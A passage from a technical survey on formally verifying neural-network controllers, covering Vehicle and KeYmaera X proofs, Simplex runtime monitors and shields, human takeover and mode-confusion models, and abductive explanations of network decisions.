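so the car always stays within $1.75 + 1.25 = 3$ units of the middle. The sensor is off by at most 0.25 and therefore never reads more than 3.25. This closes the circle, because the next input is again one for which the network's property holds. The induction continues forever, however strong the wind becomes. Daggitt and colleagues note that reachability tools could not prove this theorem, since they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

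Finding $\psi$ takes judgement. If the road extended only 2 units to each side, the network's tolerance would be 0.25, which training might not achieve. A tolerance of 2 would be easier to meet, but the road would have to extend 3.75 units to each side.

### The Vehicle language

One could try to define the network inside the theorem prover too. Earlier attempts to do this ran into problems of scale and supported only three kinds of network operation, while the machine-learning library PyTorch has 3,500. Daggitt and colleagues therefore keep the network outside and state $\psi$ in a small language called Vehicle. In slightly simplified form, the crosswind property looks like this:

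```
@network
steer : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
nearFormula = forall x .
  (-3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25)
    => -1.25 < steer x ! 0 + 2*(x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25
```

Here `x ! 0` is the new sensor reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one. Vehicle translates the property into a penalty for training the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a file for a theorem prover. Because all three come from the same specification, nobody can accidentally verify one property and use another in the system proof.

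Vehicle supports four theorem provers, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all of them. Agda was the first, mainly because the developers knew it well. Its standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports fractions instead. Rocq and Isabelle/HOL have much larger mathematical libraries than Agda's. Imandra is an industrial system that banks use to verify financial software. Supporting a prover took 775 lines of prover code on average, compared with 64,000 lines for Vehicle's links to training and verification tools.

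In the exported file, the network appears as an unknown function, and $\psi$ appears as an axiom or assumption that the theorem prover accepts without proof. If a bug in Marabou causes it to wrongly report $\psi$ as proved, the theorem prover cannot detect the error, because it has no access to the weights. The final theorem also relies on Vehicle's translation. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can at least detect whether the network file has changed since verification. It would be better for the verifier to supply a proof that the theorem prover can check, and Imandra already has a checker for proofs from Marabou.

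### An antibiotic dose that is safe at any time

Daggitt and colleagues also used the method on a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit $C_\text{safe}$.

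A single dose $D$ first raises the concentration as the body absorbs it and then lowers it as the body eliminates it:

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the volume of blood, and $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates of absorption and elimination. The peak comes at time $\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$. The property $\psi$ requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak never exceed $C_\text{safe}$.

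To see what this means for the network, suppose that absorption is twice as fast as elimination. The peak is then $D/2V$. With a volume of 50 litres, a limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a current concentration of 20, the network may give at most

$$D = 2 \times 50 \times (30 - 20) = 1{,}000 \text{ milligrams}$$

At a concentration of 30, it has to give exactly 0, since a second property rules out negative doses.

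The system proof is an induction over doses. It assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak concentration. By the time the patient receives a new dose, the concentration from every earlier dose has therefore peaked and can only fall. The new dose adds at most its peak. By $\psi$, that peak plus the current concentration is within the limit, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and holds for any positive, unequal values of $k_a$ and $k_e$, but Marabou's check of the network is valid only for the values the engineer enters.

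Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover a neural controller of a continuous process over unlimited time. The medical model is very simplified. It treats the body as a single container of blood, the training data were simulated, and the network receives the exact concentration rather than a measurement. An engineer could allow for measurement error by subtracting a margin from the limit, as the planner did with the camera's 2 metres. The theorem also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave antibiotics would satisfy it.

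### Two highway networks that failed

The medical network was trained to satisfy its property. A harder test is whether networks trained in the usual way, by trial and error in a simulator, have the property that a system proof needs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, ran this test for a car on a single highway lane.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which describes systems as programs that can contain differential equations. In this logic, $[\alpha]\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. The safety theorem has the form

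$$\text{safe start} \;\Rightarrow\; [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{no collision}$$

where the star stands for any number of repetitions, so the theorem has no time limit. Like a barrier certificate, the proof relies on a condition that every repetition preserves.

The control part describes a whole range of permitted actions instead of one controller. The car ahead may accelerate or brake at any moment. Let $b$ be the braking rate that one's own car can always achieve, $B$ the hardest braking of the car ahead, $L$ the length of a car, and $v$ and $v_o$ the two speeds. If both cars brake fully from now on, they don't collide as long as the distance between their fronts is more than

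$$\frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2B} + L$$

A car that does anything other than brake needs more room, because it may not be able to reconsider until its next decision, up to $T$ seconds later. With an acceleration $a$ in the meantime, the extra distance is

$$\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{aT^2}{2} + vT\right)$$

For example, let both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with $b = 5$, $B = 8$, $L = 5$ and $T = 1$:

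| Action until the next decision | Distance must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 38.75 m |
| Keep the same speed | 68.75 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 103.75 m |

Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that respects these limits never hits the car ahead. The proof holds for all permitted values of the constants, even if reaction time and braking power vary during the drive. A similar proof covers a car approaching from behind.

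The network chooses between braking, keeping speed and accelerating. The remaining step is to prove that, in every state where braking would still prevent a crash, the network never chooses an action for which the distance is too short. The distance limits contain squared speeds, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a verifier that can handle such terms.

The first network was trained in highway-env, a widely available simulator. NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network's choice breaks the limits. Simulations started from one point in each region produced 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The simulated cars rarely brake hard, so the network had not learned to allow for hard braking.

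For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops much more common in training and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a car braking hard in front of it. But NCubeV still found 11,059 bad regions, and simulations from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. Because the verifier deliberately picked the starting points, these figures don't measure how often the network would crash in ordinary use, but they show that 1,000 runs without a crash can miss many unsafe situations.

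The system proof was therefore complete, but neither network had the property it requires, so the proof did not apply to a car driven by either one. The proved limits are still useful because a program can check them while the car is driving.

The study also found that the simulator did not match its written description. In the original setup, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before training. Even then, the car crashed in 221 of the simulated cases despite making an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

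### Interfaces around foundation models

Some newer designs for cars and drones use foundation models (large models trained on very broad data), such as language models and models that interpret images and text together. Nobody can currently state a suitable $\psi$ for these models, let alone prove it. In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers build explicit interfaces around such a model and concentrate proofs on what happens at those interfaces, rather than try to prove the whole model correct.

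The central interface is a symbolic world model, a structured description of the surroundings that other software can read. For example, an entry might record a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, moving left. Each entry should also include its units and coordinate system, how uncertain it is, how long it remains valid and which evidence supports it. The system should record anything it cannot identify as "unknown" rather than guess. Planning software that reads only this description can be written as conventional code and verified by conventional proof methods.

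Zheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of proof around the model. Proofs about contracts show that each part's guarantee meets the next part's assumption. Proofs about interfaces show that the exchanged data means the same thing on both sides. Proofs about transformations show that no safety-relevant information is lost when data is converted, as it could be when a probability of 60% becomes a plain "yes". The "brake" command in the highway simulator is an example of an interface error, because the word stood for a different action on each side.

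The agenda grew out of a seminar in Japan in March 2026. The seminar's report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), records the participants' view that full verification of realistic machine-learning pipelines remains out of reach, and that a symbolic world model could let engineers certify parts of a pipeline independently. One participant, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, made the more ambitious proposal of verifying small open language models directly, such as one with 135 million weights, since the best verifiers can already analyse some networks of about that size.

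As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the interfaces still rely on the hardest assumption, that the world model matches the street. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the planner can behave exactly as proved and still hit the pedestrian. The approach is progress because it makes the planner provable and leaves only this assumption open. But the agenda is a research programme and does not include a complete system verified this way.

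### When a contract holds only with some probability

The camera contract in the table is also unrealistic. Nobody can prove that a camera network is never more than 2 metres off, and engineers can usually offer at most a statistical statement.

Conformal prediction is a common way to obtain a probabilistic bound on a network's error. An engineer measures the network's error on 999 images that weren't used in training and sorts the errors by size. For a new image drawn in the same way, the error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th smallest error. The method requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But the requirement that new images be drawn in the same way is hard to satisfy in a closed loop, because the planner's decisions influence which images the camera takes next.

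Probabilities along a chain of contracts add up. If $p_i$ is the probability that assumption $i$ fails, then

$$P(\text{at least one assumption fails}) \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

This is true even if the failures are related. If the camera contract fails in one hour of driving out of 1,000 and the brake contract in one out of 100,000, the system proof applies to at least 99.899% of hours. A perfect proof of the planner adds 0 to the sum of the failure rates, but it cannot offset the camera's failure rate.

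The sum also runs over time. At ten readings per second, an hour has 36,000 readings. With an error probability of 1% per reading, the sum is 360, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee with this bound that the camera contract fails in at most one hour out of 1,000, the error probability per reading would have to be below 1 in 36 million. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 108 million independent test readings without a single error. Driving for 3,000 hours would produce that many readings, but successive images are far from independent.

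A better option is to prove the system safe under a weaker assumption. If the planner brakes at 50 metres instead of 44, the extra 6 metres cover the distance the car travels during three bad readings in a row. The contract then fails only if four successive readings are bad. If errors were independent, the probability of this would be $0.01^4$ at any given moment and at most 0.00036 over an hour.

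Multiplying error probabilities, unlike adding them, requires the errors to be independent. Perception errors tend to come in runs, as with the people in dark coats, so the probability of four bad readings could be close to the probability of one. Adding a different type of sensor, such as radar, helps more than taking more images with the same camera, unless both sensors fail in the same weather.

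Zheng and colleagues list assume-guarantee reasoning with probabilistic perception among the open problems. They also warn against merging proofs, statistics and test results into a single confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions.

### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding software

The software $S$ around a network needs proofs too, and the effort they took used to be a good reason not to attempt them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123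 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

Nobody could read that many lines, or needs to, because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes language models particularly well suited to writing proofs, since they can try again after a rejection. AI-written software proofs therefore have an advantage over the network property in Vehicle, which the theorem prover has to take on trust.

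The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that call the libraries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

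Contracts depend on such properties even when they don't state them. The proof that the planner brakes at 44 metres assumes that no other program overwrites the planner's memory, but a bug in the library that decodes camera images could let an attacker overwrite it. Proofs that take little work to produce could remove many of these unstated assumptions. AI could probably also write system proofs like the 1,200-line one for the antibiotic device.

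Proof methods don't help anyone decide what to prove. A planner whose software never crashes may still brake too late. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the highway study supports it. KeYmaera X checked each of the main safety proofs in less than 20 seconds, but people had to discover that "brake" could make the simulated car speed up.

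## Runtime monitors, backup controllers and human takeover

Neither highway network kept to the distances that Prebet and colleagues had proved safe, but a program in the car could enforce them by braking whenever the network chooses an action that needs more room than is available.

Such a reliable override makes a learning component controllable in the sense used so far. Control engineers instead call a system controllable if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other. A car with working pedals and a steering wheel meets that definition even if nobody can overrule the network that operates them.

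### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for overruling a network is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first used it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally operates the system. Nobody has to trust it.
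- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It only has to keep the system safe.
- The monitor watches the state of the system and switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The network may be far more capable than the backup controller, but its commands reach the brakes only while the monitor lets them through.

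The switching rule must account for the delay before the brakes respond. The brakes in the previous section's stationary-obstacle example deliver 6 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds of a command. If all the backup does is brake fully, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 33.3 metres to stop once the brakes respond. A monitor that waits until the obstacle is that close switches too late, because the car travels 6 metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at 8.5 metres per second (31 kilometres per hour).

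As in the highway proof, the monitor also has to allow for what the network might do before the next check. If checks take place every 0.1 seconds, a car that the monitor leaves to the network now may not begin to brake for another $t = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$ seconds. In the worst case, it accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ during that time. It then covers $vt + at^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + at$ before it starts to slow down at the rate $b$. The network may therefore stay in charge only if the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

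$$d \;>\; vt + \frac{at^2}{2} + \frac{(v + at)^2}{2b}$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, this gives:

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 14.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 45.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 93.4 m |

The safety proof proceeds by induction over the checks. If the inequality holds at one check, then wherever the network has taken the car by the next check, the car can still stop in time. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it applies to networks of any size.

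For a more complicated system, engineers replace the formula with a set of states from which the backup is certain to succeed. They can calculate this set in advance, for instance with a barrier certificate for the backup controller. Zheng and colleagues also suggest running a reachability analysis during operation, though Nesti and colleagues warn that this may take more computing power than a real-time system has available.

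### Shields

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller, at least until the danger has passed, whereas a shield corrects single actions. Suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second, 44 metres from the obstacle, and the network outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A Simplex monitor would brake fully. Solving the inequality for $a$ shows that any acceleration below about 1.85 is still safe, so a shield could reduce the command to just under that and leave the network in control. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) mentions replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one as an option when actions are continuous. The filter is separate from the learning algorithm, so designers can combine it with any algorithm.

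A shield can also remove unsafe actions before the network chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that does this in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent has to avoid lava. The software builds a probabilistic model of the world, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and hides actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. This also protects the agent during training, when it would otherwise learn to avoid lava by entering it.

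With a threshold of 0.01 per action, the risk over a whole run can be much higher than 1%. An agent that repeatedly takes an action with a 1% chance of disaster has a 63% chance of disaster within 100 repetitions. A shield is also only as reliable as its test for safe actions. Some shields use a learned certificate for this, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that such shields guarantee nothing if the certificate is unverified.

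### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the Simplex architecture into two machines. They treated neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and did not try to verify theirs. They also distrusted the software that runs the networks, because machine-learning libraries are large, have many points of entry for attackers and sometimes deliver results late.

In both machines, a single chip runs both controllers. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separates the network and its Linux system from the monitor, the backup and the motor controls. The network can only send commands across this boundary, and the software on the other side can ignore them.

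The first machine balances a pole at the end of a rotating arm. Its network has 769 adjustable numbers, and its backup is a linear formula. To find out which states the backup can recover from, Nesti and colleagues calculated an ellipsoid

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

where $x$ contains two angles and their rates of change, and $P$ is a table of constants. The monitor calculates the left-hand side every 2 milliseconds. When it reaches 1, the backup takes over, and the network gets control back only once the value has fallen below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pole hard enough, the network began to lose its balance, the backup recovered it, and the network resumed.

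The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest cycle through the network and back took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

Unlike the braking formula, the switching rule for the pendulum tests only the current state. To guarantee safety, it would have to test the worst state the network could cause before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left the prediction out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was already conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested the ellipsoid by simulating runs from its boundary with slightly different physical constants. The backup recovered from every state they tested, but they tested only a sample of states, so the results do not prove that the pendulum is safe.

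The second machine is a rover that follows a 20-metre course through the laboratory's corridors. A LiDAR uses laser light to measure the free distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side ten times per second. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed first to 1.5 and then to 1 metre per second. In the zone closest to the obstacle, the monitor stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

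Nesti and colleagues drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Finally, they simulated an attacker who doubles the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual and the monitor repeatedly slowed it down, but it finished the course.

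They set the zone limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. They kept the side zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this safe because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack raised that limit to 2 metres per second, so this reasoning no longer applied. The rover still did not hit a wall.

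### False alarms, shared sensors and lost performance

A more cautious monitor prevents more accidents but also causes more unnecessary stops. If a car's monitor makes ten checks per second and one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 2.8 hours. On a motorway, each stop could cause a rear-end collision. Some systems, such as aircraft and balancing pendulums, cannot safely stop at all, so their backup controllers have to keep them flying or balanced.

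The monitor can also fail if it gets the distance $d$ from the same camera network as the planner. If that network misses an obstacle, the monitor calculates as if the road were clear and never switches to the backup. The rover's backup therefore uses only LiDAR.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines the same idea for cars. Its safety layer uses a conventional LiDAR algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detection range also limits the car's speed. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ 0.2 metres, the algorithm would be guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high only within 40 metres, and the braking formula would allow about 18.5 metres per second (67 kilometres per hour).

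They tested the design in a driving simulator with parked obstacles, no traffic and clear weather. To imitate a network that misses an obstacle, they replayed its commands from an empty road. Each design had ten runs per situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Network with LiDAR safety layer | 0 | 1 |
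| The same, with lane data from the network | 0 | 7 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for harmless obstacles in nine runs out of ten because it could not determine which lane the obstacles were in. Every run ended once the car had stopped, so the experiment does not show how long a real car would be delayed.

Giving the safety layer the network's lane data improved this considerably, though safety standards normally forbid using unverified outputs this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other and only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the car may only ease off the accelerator for an obstacle in its own lane, where the stricter design would brake. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. However, in their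 experiment one model computed both outputs from the same sensors, so a single cause could make both wrong.

Another way to recover performance is to tell the planner about the obstacle and let it find a new route before the safety layer brakes. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way.

### Modelling a driver

In many systems the backup is a person. For example, an automated car may issue a takeover request to its driver because of an obstacle ahead. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is the interval from the request until the automation disengages. Engineers need a model of the driver to prove that the handover is safe.

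The most cautious model allows any choice within stated limits. If the driver may take over at any moment within 8 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car must make its request at least

$$30 \times 8 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 315 \text{ metres}$$

before the obstacle. The proof covers every reaction time up to 8 seconds and none above it.

A probabilistic model instead gives a risk. Suppose an attentive driver has a 50% chance of taking over in each second, a distracted driver has a 20% chance, and 10% of drivers are distracted. The chance that nobody has taken over after 8 seconds is

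$$0.9 \times 0.5^8 + 0.1 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.020$$

Distracted drivers account for more than four fifths of this risk. A model with only one type of driver and the average chance of 47% per second would put the risk at 0.6%, less than a third of the true figure. The model therefore has to include attention as a state, although no sensor can observe it directly.

A person can also be modelled as a state machine whose states represent what the person currently believes or is doing. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes task models, which break an activity down into observable steps, from cognitive models, which represent the thinking behind those steps. In a task model, the engineer has to add possible errors, such as a forgotten step, by hand. A cognitive model can produce errors by itself, but it is more complex and therefore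 harder to verify. Wang and Pinto found that the formal models they surveyed generally offer little support for uncertainty.

### A pilot who may choose

VerticalCAS, the ARCH-COMP benchmark missing from the earlier table, models a pilot who responds to advice by choosing from a few vertical accelerations. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder that flies level below it. Every second, one of nine small networks gives advice such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and the previous advice determines which network is used. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose $-g/8$, 0 or $g/8$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared. After "do not descend" or a first instruction to climb, the choices are $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$ until the aircraft complies.

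Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, $r$ the aircraft's climb rate and $a$ the chosen acceleration. One second later,

$$h' = h - r - \tfrac{a}{2}, \qquad r' = r + a$$

The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below. The specification requires the vertical distance to exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, for every choice the pilot might make.

In one example, the starting distance is 129 feet, the aircraft initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, and the networks advise against descending from the start. If the pilot always chooses the middle value, $7g/24$, the distances after one, two and three seconds are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet, and the aircraft is climbing again. With $g/4$, the distances are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, which violates the specification.

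The 2026 tools could not efficiently handle every choice, so the rules let them assume a pilot who always picks the middle value, or one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

| Initial descent | Pilot always picks the middle value | Pilot always picks the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
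| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, JuliaReach tested only the middle value, and immrax has no listed result. No case took longer than 0.4 seconds.

The last two rows provide little information about the networks, because no advice could have satisfied the specification. If the intruder starts 129 feet below and the vertical gap is closing at 25.5 feet per second, even an immediate upward acceleration of $g/3$ leaves only 99.5 feet between the aircraft after two seconds. The violations are not near-collisions either, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

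The proofs in the first row cover only two particular pilots, but the specification covers all pilots. With three options each second, there are up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of choices in ten seconds. Always choosing the value that looks worst may not lead to the worst outcome, because each choice can change the next advice.

### Mode confusion

The pilot in the VerticalCAS model always knows the current advice, but real operators can be wrong about what a machine is doing, which engineers call mode confusion. Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* that pilots' mistaken beliefs about an autopilot's state have led to multiple crashes.

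Mode confusion occurs when a system's actual mode differs from the mode its operator believes it is in. If a driver presses the brake pedal, the cruise control switches off and the driver knows it is off. If a dirty sensor switches it off and the driver misses the warning sound, the driver still believes it is on. Given a model that includes both the actual and the believed mode, a model checker, which is a program that explores every reachable state, can find each sequence of events that leads to a mismatch. Engineers can then change the design, for example by repeating the sound until the driver responds. Wang and Pinto list typical causes of mode confusion, including mode changes that the operator did not command and missing feedback about them.

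Damm and colleagues make beliefs a basic part of any HCPS model. Their reference architecture describes people, machines and organisations in the same terms. Each has goals, capabilities and an internal state, which for a person includes alertness, frustration and short-term memory. Each also has eight layers of functions, and every layer has its own beliefs about the surroundings. The model also includes the ground truth, which is the surroundings as an all-knowing observer would see them.

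This lets engineers require that, for everything relevant to a goal, belief and ground truth differ by at most a set margin after a set delay. For example, a driver might have to know within two seconds that the cruise control is off. The crosswind proof's limit of 0.25 on the sensor error is the same kind of requirement for a machine. The architecture lets engineers state both in the same terms, but they still have to find out how quickly real drivers notice a change.

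Observations of crews show how easily beliefs go wrong. *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) analyses a recording that Edwin Hutchins made of three pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. Air traffic control told the crew to change radio frequency, and the captain failed to repeat the new frequency as the rules require. The first officer looked at him and then said the number. Half a minute later the captain missed an instruction to climb faster, and the first officer supplied that too. Colleagues corrected both lapses within seconds, which would not be possible in the single-pilot aircraft that Wang and Pinto have in mind.

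Mental models are also hard to measure. Some researchers have proposed building them from questionnaires, but Wang and Pinto consider accurate extraction an unsolved problem. Another weakness of logics of knowledge and belief is that they usually assume people know every consequence of what they know. Researchers have still used these logics to reconstruct the crash of Air France flight 447, including the investigators' conclusion that the pilots no longer believed their displays.

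### Late and poor takeovers

Most experiments on takeover use driving simulators, where researchers can control the traffic, the warning and the distraction. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), these studies found that takeover time depends strongly on conditions but does not by itself show whether a takeover was safe. A driver may grab the wheel quickly without having understood the situation, so researchers also measure braking, steering and how closely the car passes the obstacle. A formal model that counts every takeover within 8 seconds as a success leaves out takeovers that are fast but unsafe.

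Takeovers in real traffic are harder to measure. Drivers using partial automation often intervene without a request from the car, so there is no starting point for measuring their reaction time.

A human backup can become less effective when the automation improves. Wang and Pinto cite research in which people missed more failures of an automated system when it was more reliable. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 99% of the failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 100,000 hours. If a new network fails only once in 10,000 hours but the driver is more relaxed and catches only 90%, the rate of uncaught failures stays the same.

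### Formal methods for systems with operators

Lu Feng of the University of Virginia has led a research programme on these problems since 2020. In her project summary, *NSF CAREER*, she says that formal methods for systems with human operators are still at an early stage, and argues that operators, who have their own intentions and beliefs, are more than part of the environment. The programme aims to build probabilistic models of hidden mental states from sensor data, verify systems that contain these models, and test the results in studies with people.

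One of its goals is to verify models whose probabilities are known only as ranges. In the takeover example, if between 5% and 20% of drivers are distracted, the risk that nobody takes over within 8 seconds is between 1.2% and 3.7%, and engineers can design for the higher figure.

Feng also worked on a monitor that predicts safety problems while the system is running. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied it to insulin pumps, whose safety depends on what patients eat and how their bodies react. A neural network predicts a range of blood sugar levels for each future moment. Suppose the range is 60 to 80 milligrams per decilitre at one moment and 40 to 65 later, and the level must always stay above 70. Subtracting 70 gives margins of −10 to 10 and −30 to −5. The monitor takes the lowest lower bound, −30,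 and the lowest upper bound, −5. Because even −5 is below zero, the monitor predicts that the patient's blood sugar will fall too low unless something changes.

The controller then stops the continuous insulin supply if the worst margin is below −20 and reduces it to 80% if the margin is between −20 and 0. Dong and colleagues tested the approach on 30 simulated patients and applied it to semi-autonomous driving. They report improvements in safety and effectiveness in both cases. They proved that the monitor evaluates the predicted ranges correctly, but not that a patient's blood sugar stays within them.

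### Is a proof about a person only as good as its model?

The VerticalCAS results support this objection. The tools proved the specification for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, assuming that the pilot reacts at once. Suppose instead that the pilot keeps descending at that rate for one second, a normal human delay, and then climbs at $g/3$, the strongest acceleration allowed. After two seconds, the vertical distance is between 95.4 and 99.4 feet, so the specification fails from every starting altitude.

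People are also harder to model than brakes, which engineers can test and replace when worn. For example, nobody can set an upper limit on how long a driver will look at a phone.

A counterexample is valid as long as a person could behave the way it describes, so it is less sensitive to gaps in the model of human behavior than a proof, which fails if the model omits something a person might do. The violation at 22.5 feet per second requires only that the pilot climb at $g/4$, which the rules explicitly allow. Similarly, a sequence of events that leads to mode confusion is worth fixing even if the driver model is crude.

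Designers can also make the proof depend less on the person. A car that asks for help 315 metres before an obstacle could keep its monitor running and brake by itself at 93.4 metres if the driver has not responded. The driver has more than 7 seconds to take over, and the proof needs no assumption about reaction time. It still needs an assumption about what the driver does after taking over, because a driver with full control can press the accelerator. Unless the car also limits acceleration, the proof holds only until the driver takes over.

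## Formal explanations of a network's decisions

Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an empty road. The driver, an engineer and a certifier may all ask why, but they need different answers. The driver has a few seconds to decide whether to take over, so "obstacle detected 20 metres ahead" is about all they can use. The engineer wants to know what made the network detect an obstacle. For example, when a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, the useful answer was a triangular shape in its training images. The certifier cares less about a single decision than about whether the explanation is true and whether the same cause could do harm elsewhere.

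An explanation that lists 300 pixels might help an engineer, but a driver could not read it while driving. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written by German companies and researchers, therefore treats producing explanations and making them understandable to people as separate research problems.

### Inputs that force a decision

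Formal explanations deal with the certifier's first concern, whether the explanation is true. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that forces the decision as long as they keep their actual values, whatever the other inputs do. It must also be minimal, meaning that leaving out any one of its inputs would break the guarantee. If $\hat{x}$ is the actual input and $S$ the set, the guarantee is

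$$\text{for all } x:\quad x_i = \hat{x}_i \text{ for every } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decision}(x) = \text{decision}(\hat{x})$$

Take the two-input network from the section on proving properties, $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, and let the car brake if $y \ge 1$. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ the output is 2, so the car brakes. If $x_1$ stays at 1, neither sum can be negative, and

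$$y = (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) = 2$$

for every $x_2$. Keeping $x_2$ at 0 is not enough, because $x_1 = 0$ would give $y = 0$. The explanation is therefore $x_1$ alone.

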